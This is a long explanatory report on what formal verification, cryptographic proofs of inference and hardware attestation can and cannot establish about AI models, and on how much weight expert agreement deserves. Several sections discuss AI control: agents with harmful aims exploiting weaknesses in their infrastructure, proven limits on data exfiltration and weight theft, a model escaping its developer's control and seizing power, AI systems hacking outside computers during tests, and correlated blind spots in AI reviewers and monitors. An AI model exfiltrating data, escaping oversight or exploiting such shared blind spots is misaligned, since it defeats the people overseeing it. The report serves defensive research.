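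The software that checks the proofs is part of the trusted base. Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, so someone has to compare them. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A fault in it might leak the weights, but it could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

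### Proofs about training

A proof of training could show that a developer used the data and method it declared. This takes far more computation than proving a single forward pass, because training repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update many thousands of times. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

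Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, is easier to prove because the developer can leave most of the weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a system for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes two to four minutes to prove each step, so proving a short run of 1,000 steps would take up to three days. Proving is still about 1,000 times slower than fine-tuning. At the same ratio, proving a three-month training run from scratch would take 250 years on the same machines.

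Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving the result of training instead of the process. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some test questions, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token test, however long the training took. They based this estimate on measurements of the main operations and have not timed a complete proof of the model. The score doesn't show how much computing power the developer used or whether the training data included stolen documents.

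### Hardware attestation

Secure chips offer a quicker way to check what a computer is running. When the computer starts a program, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If the software also reports a fingerprint of the weights, the inspector can use the same signature to check the model. The model runs at close to its normal speed with ordinary arithmetic, and nobody has to prove each calculation.

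Attestation requires the inspector to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song, the inspector must trust the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through, for example, timing or power use. Attestation also works only on chips designed for it. A regulator checking a domestic company might accept these conditions, but rival governments checking each other probably would not if one of them could pressure the manufacturer or tamper with the chips.

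### The right model may still be unsafe

An evaluator who tests a model today can't confirm that customers will get the same one. Proofs of inference solve this problem if the evaluator demands them during the tests and customers later receive proofs that match the same commitment. The test results then apply to the model customers are using. In the earlier bound on the chance of harm, this lowers the risk that the deployed system is not the one examined.

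However, a dangerous model can produce equally valid proofs. If the payment agent accepts a forged invoice, the proof confirms only that the approved model accepted it. Wang excludes poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. Even a proof of a good score on a safety test shows only how the model answered those questions. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as a broader guarantee of safety.

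*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to combining the two kinds of proof. Its system, PANDA, uses CROWN's linear bounds to prove that a network's classification stays the same for all inputs close to a chosen one, while keeping the weights secret. The proof doesn't show that the classification is correct. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof takes five minutes and checking it takes ten seconds. FlashProve handles a model about 140,000 times as large, but each of its proofs covers only one calculation, whereas a PANDA proof covers every input in a range.

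These proofs also can't show that no other copy of the model is running. A company could attach a valid proof to every reply it sends to customers while its own staff used a copy without safeguards, or a thief could run a stolen copy in another country. To rule this out, an inspector would have to account for every computer able to run the model. Attestation can cover the chips on the inspector's list, but it can't show that the list is complete.

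### What laws and proposals require

The outside checks in law and policy mostly rely on a broader idea of verification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) urged AI developers to make claims that outsiders could test against evidence. It recommended work on independent audits, secure hardware and precise measurement of computing power. It distinguished this broader idea from formal verification and acknowledged that not all important claims can be verified.

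Illinois has gone furthest towards mandatory audits in the United States. From 2028, its law SB 315 requires large developers of leading models to hire an independent auditor every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The audit covers the company's conduct and does not require a formal proof about its models.

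Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures requires formal proof either.

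The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts and concluded that the US government can't verify what leading AI companies claim about their models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Respondents blamed too little investment in testing, a lack of independent evaluation and the absence of reliable benchmarks. These are calls for better measurement, not for formal proof.

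This is a sensible order of priorities for claims about behaviour, since no developer could prove that a leading model will never help someone build a weapon. But a law could already require proofs of narrower claims, for example that a random sample of replies came from the model that an auditor tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They would not be enough to enforce Amodei's waiting period, because they cover only replies to customers. An inspector would also need to know that no copy of the new model was already helping with research inside the company.

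### Who writes the specification

A developer benefits from a specification that its model will pass, while an inspector wants one that covers the harm but usually knows less about the system. Under the Illinois law, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises it, developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, which must cover subjects such as catastrophic risk and cybersecurity. A company can make its framework easier to follow by promising little on each subject, but outsiders can read the published framework and see what it promised.

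Giving the job to the government creates other problems. A US executive order of June 2026, EO 14409, sets up a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside experts able to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, while government agencies keep the final decision. The experts in the institute's survey worried instead that the government relies so heavily on the industry's expertise that companies could end up shaping the rules.

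Cryptography can stop the developer and the auditor from changing their positions later, though it can't determine what a specification should contain. In Liang and colleagues' scheme, the auditor first fixes the scoring method and the range of acceptable scores, and so can't change that range after seeing the score. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions, and so can't train the model for those particular questions.

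Each PANDA proof covers a specified input and a range around it, so an inspector should choose both. Otherwise, a developer could search for inputs where its network happens to be stable and prove only those cases. Who sets the limits in FlashProve-Next also matters, because those limits determine how much of a reply a provider may fake.

The customer can write the specification for the payment gate, because it is the customer's money and the rule fits in a sentence. Tests for dangerous knowledge are harder to agree on, because publishing the questions could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass. A government agency could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its secret test in advance, then let reviewers with security clearance confirm that it had used that test. The reviewers would still have to judge whether the test measures the danger people care about.

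## What experts have recommended

Most experts who recommend formal verification for AI want developers to apply it to the computers and software around a model. Few suggest that anyone could prove a leading model will behave safely. Many of these experts have a financial interest in verification, because they sell it or related services, or receive funding to work on it.

### How security experts ranked formal verification

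In June 2026 RAND, an American research institute, published *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure*, by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving, who reportedly consulted 23 experts. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a public discussion page about the RAND study, the report examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. That question doesn't cover the model's own behaviour, so an expert could be sure that formal methods can secure a data centre and still think that nobody can prove a chatbot honest.

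RAND has a stake in whether formal verification is feasible. Its Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded a project, described in Galois' *High Voltage*, to verify part of Linux with help from AI.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares formal verification with other ways to make AI more secure. Steratore, who works at RAND, is an author of both studies. The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The organisers invited people with substantial experience in AI, cybersecurity or national security, both individually and through professional networks, so the group was not a random sample of experts.

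Formal verification ranked ninth in importance. Participants were rating a narrower project than the name suggests, which was to develop provable ways of preventing an AI with harmful aims from taking specific actions, such as copying data out of the company without permission.

The ranking depends heavily on how the researchers combined the ratings. They converted the five possible ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then took the average, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. Formal verification, in ninth place, scored between 33.14 and 35.54. If all 14 participants rated it, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have added 6.4 points and moved it to sixth place or higher, while the reverse change would have dropped it out of the top ten.

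Permission frameworks, which control what an AI agent may do, came third with a score of 46. The payment gate is a simple example. The participants therefore rated building such gates as more important than proving things about them, although changing about two ratings would have made the scores equal.

Formal verification did much worse on cost-effectiveness. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts to do the same thing. Gekker and colleagues then calculated

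cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula assumes that a new project will share the credit equally with those already under way. A public collection of security tools and advice scored highest, at 2.29, while formal verification scored at most about 0.03. The collection's importance score was only 8.75, far lower than formal verification's, but it was divided by less than 4 because the collection was so easy and so neglected. Formal verification's importance score was divided by more than 900. The result doesn't show how much of that is due to the difficulty of the work and how much to the number of groups already doing it. The experts also estimated the effort before Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their AI-written proofs in the autumn of 2026, so their estimates may now be too high.

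Methods for auditing AI companies scored 36.83 for importance, only slightly more than formal verification, but their cost-effectiveness score of 1.74 was about fifty times as high as formal verification's. The published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities nevertheless omits auditing methods. On these figures, someone with a limited budget for outside checks should pay for audits first.

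### Proofs that would confine an AI agent

After the workshop, individual specialists wrote about each priority, drawing on the discussion and their own knowledge. The chapter on formal verification warns that AI agents may become so fast and numerous that people can't observe a substantial share of their actions. Some agents might also try to exploit weaknesses in the systems that run them, because they have developed harmful aims or an attacker has tampered with their training data. Proofs could remove whole classes of such weaknesses, and AI may now make the proofs affordable.

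One suggested project would prove a limit on how much data an agent can send to the outside world. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so with a proven limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need nearly two years to copy it out over the network. The limit would not protect a password, which fits in a few bytes. A popular chatbot would also need a much higher limit, because its replies to users add up to far more than a gigabyte a day. The idea therefore suits agents that work inside a company better than those that serve the public.

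Other projects concern what agents can do to one another. An operator might write a rule such as "agent A can communicate with agent B but not agent C", and software would turn it into network settings and prove that the settings enforce the rule. When several agents share a computer to save money, a proof could establish a limit on how quickly information can pass between them. Gekker and colleagues also suggest verifying the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, and proving that records of agents' actions are complete and unaltered. They point out that some of this work is easier inside an AI company than in an ordinary cloud service, because the operator has less need to keep data private from itself and can inspect the network traffic.

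Another suggestion is that when an AI rewrites a program to make it faster, a verifier could prove that the new version behaves like the old one. The old program then serves as the specification, which avoids much of the difficulty of writing one in formal language. However, the new version would provably keep the old one's mistakes, such as the payment gate's midnight loophole.

Gekker and colleagues also see proofs as an alternative to having one AI review another's work. Many companies require two people to approve a sensitive action, which helps because two people seldom make the same mistake. But two AI agents trained on similar data may both miss the same problem or fall for the same trick. A proof checker doesn't share their blind spots, though people would still have to review any specification that the agents wrote.

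These projects would only limit what a model can reach, send or change, and none would prove that it does what its developer intends. The chapter's opening therefore claims too much when it describes formal verification as guaranteeing that AI systems and their infrastructure "behave exactly as intended". Elsewhere, Gekker and colleagues write more cautiously that formal verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure substantial parts of a system. They also say that their priorities for AI agents focus on the security of whole systems rather than on models in isolation.

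Several authors could benefit from the advice. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the disclosure statement lists formal verification among the recommendations that could expand its market. Three others work for Irregular, which sells security audits and tests to AI companies and governments. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, so the high score for audits also deserves some caution. RAND had reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations check for such influence. Their review may have caught unsupported conclusions, but it couldn't change who had attended the workshop.

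### Advice to governments and operators of infrastructure

Some of the strongest claims for formal methods come from American defence advisers and concern software in general. In a report on the 2026 defence budget law, quoted in Shull (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote that formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities". The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), written by a committee advising the US government, calls them the "gold standard" for high assurance.

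The senators' claim is true only of the kinds of vulnerability that a specification rules out. Other kinds can remain, as the memory error in Lean's runtime shows, so an official who reads the claim as covering all vulnerabilities will expect too much.

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory is more cautious about AI. The discussion paper for its August 2026 workshop, *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), suggests that formal methods "can potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems. Its reason is that formal methods are predictable, unlike language models. But a proof doesn't depend on predictability. An engineer can make a language model give the same answer to the same prompt every time and still be unable to prove much about its answers to other prompts. The payment gate's proof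 holds even if the model is unpredictable. The laboratory's stated goals include expanding "programmatic opportunities", so it hopes the workshop will lead to more work in the field.

Britain's ARIA is already funding Keystone through its Safeguarded AI programme. In this project, researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL are building software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked proofs that it works correctly. One of the researchers argues in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that such software is now critical infrastructure, because businesses, governments and the public depend on it every day. An attacker who shut it down would disrupt all of them. Failing to keep customers' questions separate could be just as serious, since one graphics processor may handle questions from many customers at once.

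ARIA justifies the use of AI in its invitation to apply for this funding by saying that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the search for proofs, but not of any specification that the AI writes. Keystone will also have to handle many simultaneous requests, which the published proofs about libraries do not cover. The funding shows that ARIA considers the goal worth attempting, but the project's results will be better evidence of whether it is achievable.

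RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes specialised data centres with few features, fixed software, limited outside connections and strict physical security. Their designers would use formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. RAND believes developers could build these centres today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

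The restrictions make verification easier, because a component with few features has fewer possible states and software that doesn't change needs no new proofs. RAND acknowledges that the restrictions also limit the design's wider use. RAND funded the research from its own income and philanthropic gifts and grants, so no data centre supplier commissioned it.

Kathleen Fisher and Byron Cook make a broader case for formal verification in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. They discuss using it to protect critical software and to check that AI systems follow policies, and they expect it to help build guardrails for agents. Both know the field well and have reason to favour it. Fisher worked on formal methods at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and then at RAND before going on to lead ARIA. Cook works for Amazon Web Services, which uses automated reasoning in its products.

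Another argument for securing infrastructure, from *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, is that people would benefit from it whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. The threat of a superhuman AI could justify spending far more on it than the threat of ordinary criminals would. For example, if a model escaped from its developer's control, a well-protected power grid might make it harder for the model to seize power. This argument supports verifying the grid's software, but it gives no reason to expect the model itself to be safer.

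### Advice about the model itself

Far fewer recommendations call for proofs about a model's behavior. The 2025 position paper that calls formal methods the "principled foundation" of safe AI does recommend proofs about the trained model itself. It proposes this as a research goal, and experiments so far fall well short of it for leading models.

Some specialists in formal methods have been more doubtful. Galois, a company that sells formal verification, wrote in *Formal methods + AI* (April 2024 or earlier) that the vast majority of machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification". Its business might lead it to exaggerate what the methods can do, but it also does research for a living and could benefit from the new research it called for on this problem. Tools have improved in the more than two years since, but nobody has published a general safety proof for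 a leading language model.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers machines that can injure people, such as vehicles, and that have some components that learned from data. The committee proposes research to connect machine learning with safety engineering and identifies gaps in both learning algorithms and theory. The need for this research suggests that engineers do not yet have dependable ways to certify learned components.

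The 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI scientists, has a section on verification, which it defines as assessing whether a system works as specified, by testing as well as proof. It supports research on guaranteed safety without promising that the approach will work. Its inclusion is not surprising, because three of the eight planning committee members, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* the year before. Tegmark also helped coordinate the writing of the consensus.

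A proposal for testing can also sound like a proposal for proof when it uses the word "verification". In August 2026, Jake Taylor, who runs a company in this field, argued in Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that US policy should require consistent verification of powerful AI against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor contrasts AI systems that hacked outside computers during testing with an AI that produced mathematical results along with proofs that anyone could check. This is a good argument for asking AI to supply evidence with its work. But a benchmark is still a test and has the usual limits of testing, even if publishing it lets outsiders see what it covers.

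The table groups the main recommendations by what their authors want to verify.

| Target | Who recommends it | What they say verification can do | Basis and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, permissions and logs around AI agents | Gekker and colleagues | Guarantee limits on what agents can reach or send | Ratings by 14 people, then a specialist's analysis; one co-author's company sells oversight tools |
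| Specialised data centres | RAND | Give high assurance for critical components | Engineering design; RAND also funds verification work |
| Software that serves language models | *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* | Give strong guarantees of correctness | Plans for a project that ARIA funds |
| Defence software | Senate committee, quoted by Shull | Prove that exploitable vulnerabilities are absent | Judgement of a committee that oversees defence spending |
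| AI used in national security and infrastructure | Idaho National Laboratory | Potentially guarantee boundaries | Starting point for a workshop meant to lead to more work |
| Machines with learned components | National Academies | Needs more research | Review by an expert committee |
| A model's results on public benchmarks | Tech Policy Press | Give the public evidence that it can interpret | Opinion article; the author runs a company in the field |
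| The trained model's own behaviour | The 2025 position paper | Prove the desired safety properties | Argument for a direction of research |

The confident claims in the table are mostly about software and infrastructure. For the model's own behavior, experts recommend research or tests, and none of these sources reports that anyone has proved a frontier model safe. The experts' opinions match the experimental results, but they may be partly based on those results.

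### What expert opinion can establish

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains how to build the argument that an AI system is safe enough to use, and treats expert judgement and formal verification as different kinds of evidence. Expert judgement is useful where measurements or models are incomplete, but its quality depends on whether the experts have varied backgrounds, explain their reasoning and state how uncertain they are. The quality of a proof depends on whether the logic is sound and the verified model matches the real system.

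When someone cites a survey in support of a product, it matters whether the experts were rating importance or feasibility. If all 14 workshop participants had given formal verification a 5, this would show that they thought it very important to prevent certain actions by AI agents, but not that anyone can write the proofs. Researchers can also ask experts how feasible a project is, as Gekker and colleagues did when they asked about effort. The answers are then forecasts that people can compare with what later happens.

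Surveying more people makes the averages more stable but does not remove bias in who takes part. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 105 research areas from 53 AI specialists. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, 2020) reports answers to 30 questions from 130 prominent experts in formal methods, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. People who have spent their careers on a method are likely to think well of it. Gekker and colleagues consulted people from more varied fields, but only five of the 30 experts they invited to the first interviews took part, and only seven of about 20 gave estimates of effort. Those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

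*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) asked people in industry and universities about their experience of proving programs correct, which they can report more reliably than they can predict a technology's future. They confirmed that the work takes great expertise. They also described problems that had received less attention, including the effort of maintaining proofs, too little control over automated tools, and tools that are hard to use.

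AI could reduce the need for expertise, since it can now write long proofs. It could also make maintenance easier by repairing a proof after each change to the program. But the complaint about control may become more serious. When an automated tool fails, an engineer needs to find out whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the tool stopped before finding a proof. This could be harder when an AI has written hundreds of thousands of lines of proof that nobody has read.

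The HighVoltage project will test some of these expectations. Galois and its partner Math, Inc. plan to verify about 1,200 lines of code in the Linux kernel. The code handles the handshake that starts each connection in WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers. They want a machine-checked proof that the code follows its protocol and makes no memory errors, in far less time than people would need to write one by hand. At the pace of the original seL4 proof, 1,200 lines would take nearly three person-years. Success would show that the method works on a small, well-specified part of the software that most AI companies use. Linux has tens of millions of lines, and much of it has no specification as clear as WireGuard's.

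## How much weight agreement among sources deserves

Supporters and critics of formal verification agree on several points, such as its value for ordinary software. Their agreement is evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had they been wrong. Some of them work together, rely on the same experiments or sell related services, so counting them can exaggerate the weight of their agreement.

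### What each endorsement adds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a source endorses a claim if it is true, divided by the probability that it endorses the claim if it is false. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1. A source then endorses it, and sources of this kind endorse 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75, so the odds rise to 1.75 and belief rises from 50% to 64%.

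Now suppose six such sources endorse the claim. They are independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one source's verdict doesn't help predict the others'. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1.75⁶, or about 28.7, and belief rises to 96.6%. But if five of them copied the sixth, the six together provide only as much evidence as one, and belief rises only to 64%.

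People rarely know which of these is the case. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all six copied one source, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that all six endorse the claim is then:

if it is true: 0.9 × 0.7⁶ + 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.176

if it is false: 0.9 × 0.4⁶ + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.0437

The likelihood ratio is only about 4.0, which gives a belief of 80%. A small chance of copying weakens the evidence this much because six independent sources would all endorse a false claim about 0.4% of the time, while six copies of one source would do so 40% of the time.

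| Sources, all endorsing the claim | Odds multiply by, if independent | Odds multiply by, with a 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 269 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 72,600 | 1.8 |

In the last column, twenty unanimous sources are weaker evidence than four. Independent sources endorse even a true claim only 70% of the time, so twenty of them would almost never all agree, and unanimity suggests copying. With six sources, unanimity raises the chance of copying from 10% to about 50%. Copying always produces unanimity in this example, so a dissenter rules it out and can make the other sources more convincing. If nine of ten sources endorsed the claim and one rejected it, the odds that it is true would multiply by 77.

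### Juries with shared evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet studied a similar question about voting in 1785. Suppose that judges choose between two verdicts, and that each judge is independently right with the same probability of more than half. Condorcet's jury theorem is that the majority is more likely to be right when the (odd) number of judges is larger, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number grows. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

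The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes several reasons a majority may be little more reliable than a single judge. In one model, each judge copies an opinion leader with some probability. If each of five judges alone would be right 70% of the time, but four of them each have a 50% chance of copying the fifth, the majority is right only about 73% of the time.

Judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they see the same evidence or learned the same methods. A later theorem allows for shared evidence that misleads most judges. If the evidence does this 20% of the time, the majority verdict will be wrong about 20% of the time, even with a million judges. Experts who rely on the same few company announcements to judge what AI can verify have the same problem. If the announcements describe unrepresentative examples, consulting more of these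 experts can't correct for that.

Adding weaker judges can also reduce accuracy. If one person is right 90% of the time and two independent colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among the three is right only 79% of the time.

### Witnesses who confer or infer

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), illustrate independence with a detective story. One witness reports that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but this means little if the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest from it. An expert who reads about Anthropic's proofs and concludes that verifying software is feasible is like the witnesses who guessed. The expert's opinion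 may be right, but it adds little evidence beyond the proofs.

When n independent witnesses make the same claim, their formula becomes:

belief = a ÷ (a + (1 − a)xⁿ)

Here a is the initial probability that the claim is true, and x is the probability that a witness makes the claim when it is false, divided by the probability that the witness makes it when it is true (the inverse of the likelihood ratio). If x is 0, the witness never makes the claim when it is false, so one report is enough to establish it. If x is 1, the probability stays at a however many witnesses agree. For example, a company that would praise formal verification whether or not it worked has an x of 1, so praise from a hundred such companies is no evidence that it works.

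Philosophers have proved more general results of this kind, known as the impossibility theorems. Poston (2021) writes in *Coherence & Confirmation* that people usually take them to show that agreement adds nothing unless each report supports the claim by itself, but argues that their significance is limited.

When nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are, agreement on an unlikely detail can be especially convincing. Suppose each of two witnesses has a 50% chance of knowing who committed a crime, and otherwise names a suspect at random. If both name the same person out of ten equally likely suspects, there is a 93% chance that person is guilty. With a hundred suspects, the chance rises to 99%, even though each suspect was less likely to be guilty at the start, because two guessers would rarely pick the same name. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book on Bayesian reasoning,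 calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, similarly argues that agreement between independent witnesses can restore credibility that each lost by reporting something improbable. But two witnesses who had read the same false newspaper story would also name the same person.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers have tested independence in software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the programs' outputs decides each answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail on one input in a million.

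Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

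Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, we would expect only about 126 such tests, given how often each program failed.

Shared teaching does not explain the result well, because all the shared faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the task seem instead to have been difficult in the same way for people working independently. For example, one part was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees.

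Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one task with short programs, and that voting might still be useful. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it.

AI coding agents have since produced a similar result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original task to agents from several companies, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those passed a million more tests without failing. But two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

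Many of the programs made the same mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a straight line, that circle is enormous, although a small one would contain them. Writing the programs in different languages did not prevent shared failures. Among the programs that failed at least once, 146 pairs were written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

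Voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, but a group of three failed only 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. When two programs in a group shared a mistake, voting couldn't correct it. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so a better agent may help more than a more varied group.

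Independence is also very hard to confirm when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming it for software that needs extreme reliability. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion runs on average. Showing with 95% confidence that they fail together no more often than that would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure.

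Proof checkers can also fail together, as Lean's official kernel and Lean4Lean did.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to check another, including when they test whether an AI has translated a theorem correctly. This works best if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time.

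Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer in more than 99.8% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, so an outsider relying on public information would have counted them as separate sources.

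Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the formula is:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main set of questions, the correlation φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models would never raise the total above 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but this would have been almost 100% if their answers had been independent.

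Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the answer most of 100 people gave, and some of the questions were ambiguous. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The models are no longer among the best, but if the pattern Kim and colleagues found has continued, better ones may be even more alike.

As a rough guide, six sources with errors this correlated would count as about two independent sources. In the earlier example, they would multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 29.

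Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two judges. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then:

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that if two safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. One of its examples is a group of AI models that looks for malicious prompts. If two models each miss 1% of such prompts independently, both miss one in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, which is close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured, both miss about one in 330.

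Choosing models from different families did little to prevent both from accepting the same false claims. In one set of measurements, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The share also depended on each model's own error rate, and a model that differs more from the first can also be less accurate.

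Contradictory answers can expose some shared errors. An inspector could ask two AI reviewers whether a specification for the payment gate permits the midnight loophole, and separately whether it forbids it. If both reviewers answer yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs of questions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error without knowing the right answers. The method misses cases where both reviewers are wrong but consistent, such as when both say that the specification forbids the loophole but it permits it.

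### One AI system that proposed the same tool six times

*Emergent Formal Verification* (Untila, 2026) argues that any sufficiently complex AI system that thinks about its own safety will discover the need for formal verification. Its evidence comes from SUBSTRATE S3, an automated system that reads news feeds and writes specifications for new software products. Untila reports that within 13 days the system proposed using Z3 for eight products in six areas, including AI-written code, computer hardware and smart contracts. Z3 is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The argument depends on the claim that the system discovered the need for formal verification independently in each of the six areas.

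Part of the evidence is that the specifications share few words. Untila measured this by dividing the number of words that two specifications share by the number that appear in either, and every result was below 15%. But two specifications that each use 200 distinct words and share 50 of them would score only 14%, even though they have a quarter of their vocabulary in common. More importantly, different wording doesn't show that ideas have different origins, since two students can describe the same textbook in different words.

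Untila also points out that the products came from different news feeds and on different dates, though the paper's table gives the same date, 4 March, for two of the six products it lists. Different feeds make it less likely that a single article prompted all the proposals. But Untila acknowledges that the feeds included news about security and compliance, where verification is a common theme.

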